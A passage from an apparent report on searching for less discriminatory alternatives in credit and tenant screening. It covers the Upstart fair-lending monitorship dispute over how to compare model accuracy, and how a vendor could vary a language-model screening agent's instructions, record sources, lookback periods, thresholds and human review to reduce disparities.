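The middle rows show a weakness of the confidence-interval rule. Y qualifies when the vendor has little data and fails when it has a lot, although Y hasn't changed.

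Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build their models, to guard against claims of disparate treatment. In some companies the modelers can't see the test results either, so when they are told to change a model, they have to guess how. One company gives modelers an automatic tool that estimates the disparity without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can run it, because 150 runs might indirectly reveal people's race. The limit also gives modelers fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck.

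Interviewees said that lenders search for less discriminatory alternatives mainly because regulators regularly examine them, and much less because applicants might sue. Tenant-screening vendors face no comparable fair-housing examinations, so they have less reason to search. The pressure on lenders has also weakened since the interviews, because the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Courts, however, have consistently read the Act itself as covering disparate impact.

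### The dispute over Upstart's model

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) gives the figures behind the monitor's search for alternatives. The monitor would not recommend a version of the model whose predictions were meaningfully worse, or one that helped one group by creating a new significant disparity for another.

Two versions stood out. The error figures are in units of Upstart's own measure, which is confidential.

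| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved; figure not published | At least 0.90 |
| Loans that borrowers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The last two rows are estimates that assume the baseline's predictions were correct. Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so its revenue would have risen, but its lending partners would have earned less.

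The monitor preferred Model 2 because its error was within 10 points of the baseline's. That margin came from a standard test that divides the loans into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The standard error of the average result was 10 points. The monitor argued that Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it released the baseline, so a version within the same range should also meet its needs.

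Upstart instead tests both models on the same parts and looks at the difference between them. An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree:

| Prediction error | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 120 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 110 |
| Alternative | 104 | 126 | 95 | 114 | 136 | 115 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

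The baseline's average has a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's 115 falls within the monitor's range. But the alternative did worse on every part, and the difference has a standard error of only 0.4, so it is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method.

Upstart's paired comparison is the better way to tell whether an alternative predicts worse. The monitor was right to ask whether the difference matters to the business, but its range doesn't measure that, because the width depends partly on the amount of testing. The monitor estimated that with 15 parts, the margin would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would barely have qualified. A vendor could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how many extra missed defaults it can accept, then using the paired comparison to check whether an alternative stays within that number.

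The monitor had some evidence that small differences don't last. In a separate experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used later loans to decide which inputs to remove, which may have given the alternative an advantage. Model 2 also matched the baseline at predicting default alone. But a lender could fairly call the estimated 3.6% loss of profit material.

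Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever the ratio falls below 0.90. It rejected the range, arguing that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative has to match the baseline exactly, even elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing". By then, Upstart had replaced the model the monitor studied, and the parties were arguing about the standard for future models. Protect Borrowers' *LDF SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* instead describes the disagreement as one over a particular model.

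### Searching an agent's settings

A vendor that builds an agent on a rented language model can search for alternatives by changing what the agent reads, what it does with the information, and when a person steps in. The vendor can't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but the search isn't limited to training. Black and colleagues, who argue for a legal duty to search, include choices about what data to collect and how to handle missing values.

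| Setting | An alternative to try | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask for a substitute document before denying an incomplete file | The wording has no effect, or creates a new difference in treatment |
| Record sources | Check each eviction record against the court file | Each check costs money and time |
| Lookback periods | Count evictions for three years instead of seven | Older evictions may still predict missed rent |
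| Thresholds | Require income of 2.5 times the rent instead of three | More tenants may miss rent |
| Human review | Have staff review denials close to the cut-off | Staff may introduce disparities of their own |

Record sources are probably the best place to start. Removing eviction records that belong to someone else should make the agent more accurate, and it also reduces the disparity if such errors affect one group more often. The other changes are more likely to involve a trade-off, although some lookback periods may be longer than the evidence supports. In the Minnesota study of nonprofit housing, for example, felonies more than five years old had no significant effect on how a tenancy turned out.

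The number of combinations grows quickly. If the vendor wants to try four sets of instructions, two eviction databases, three income minimums, three lookback periods and two document deadlines, it has 144 versions to test. Because a language model's answers vary, the vendor might run each version three times. With 2,000 old applications, the agent would have to complete 864,000 screenings.

The vendor can avoid most of that work if the agent first extracts facts from the file and ordinary software then applies the landlord's rules. Only the instructions and the databases change what the agent extracts, so the vendor runs those eight versions, which means processing 48,000 files, and saves the results. It can then apply all 18 combinations of the other settings to the saved facts with almost no extra computing. To test a longer deadline this way, it needs old files that show when documents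 arrived, including those that came after the old deadline. If the language model makes the final decision, the vendor has to run every version in full, or change one setting at a time and then combine the most promising changes.

A looser rule approves people whom the landlord used to reject, so the vendor has to estimate how much rent they would miss, using the methods for missing outcomes described earlier. A version that only changes which of the previously accepted people are approved doesn't need these estimates, but such versions are rare.

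The landlord's real staff can't take part in 144 tests, so the vendor should first use the evaluation files to choose a few finalists. The staff should then review a sample of cases without knowing which version produced each one. The vendor should check the winning version on holdout applications and run a paired test, because new instructions can reduce the overall gap while making the agent treat applicants differently based on their names. The instructions must also be the same for applicants of every race.

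The best settings for one language model may not be the best for its replacement, so the vendor should repeat the search when the model changes.

### Which methods have been tried on agents

Researchers have tested some of these changes on language models, though mostly on models that made a single decision.

| Method | What researchers or lenders have tried it on | Can a vendor use it without changing the weights? |
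|---|---|---|
| Retraining and selecting | Public datasets and Upstart's credit model | No |
| Dropping inputs | Lenders' credit models | Yes, by withholding a type of record |
| Disparity penalty | Models trained on invented data | No |
| Exact optimization | Linear models | Only for a separate scorecard |
| New instructions | Language models deciding on mortgages and jobs | Yes |
| Adding a step that reviews earlier answers | A chain of four language-model agents | Yes |

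Instructions to avoid bias worked in some of these experiments and failed in others. None of the experiments searched an agent's record sources, lookback periods, thresholds and human review together, so a vendor can't use them to predict how much such a search would achieve. A vendor with an open-weight model can also retrain it with a disparity penalty, but would then need rent records for thousands of tenants and would face the legal doubts about using race in training. Changing a lookback period avoids both problems, and the vendor can use saved files to count the applicants it excludes.
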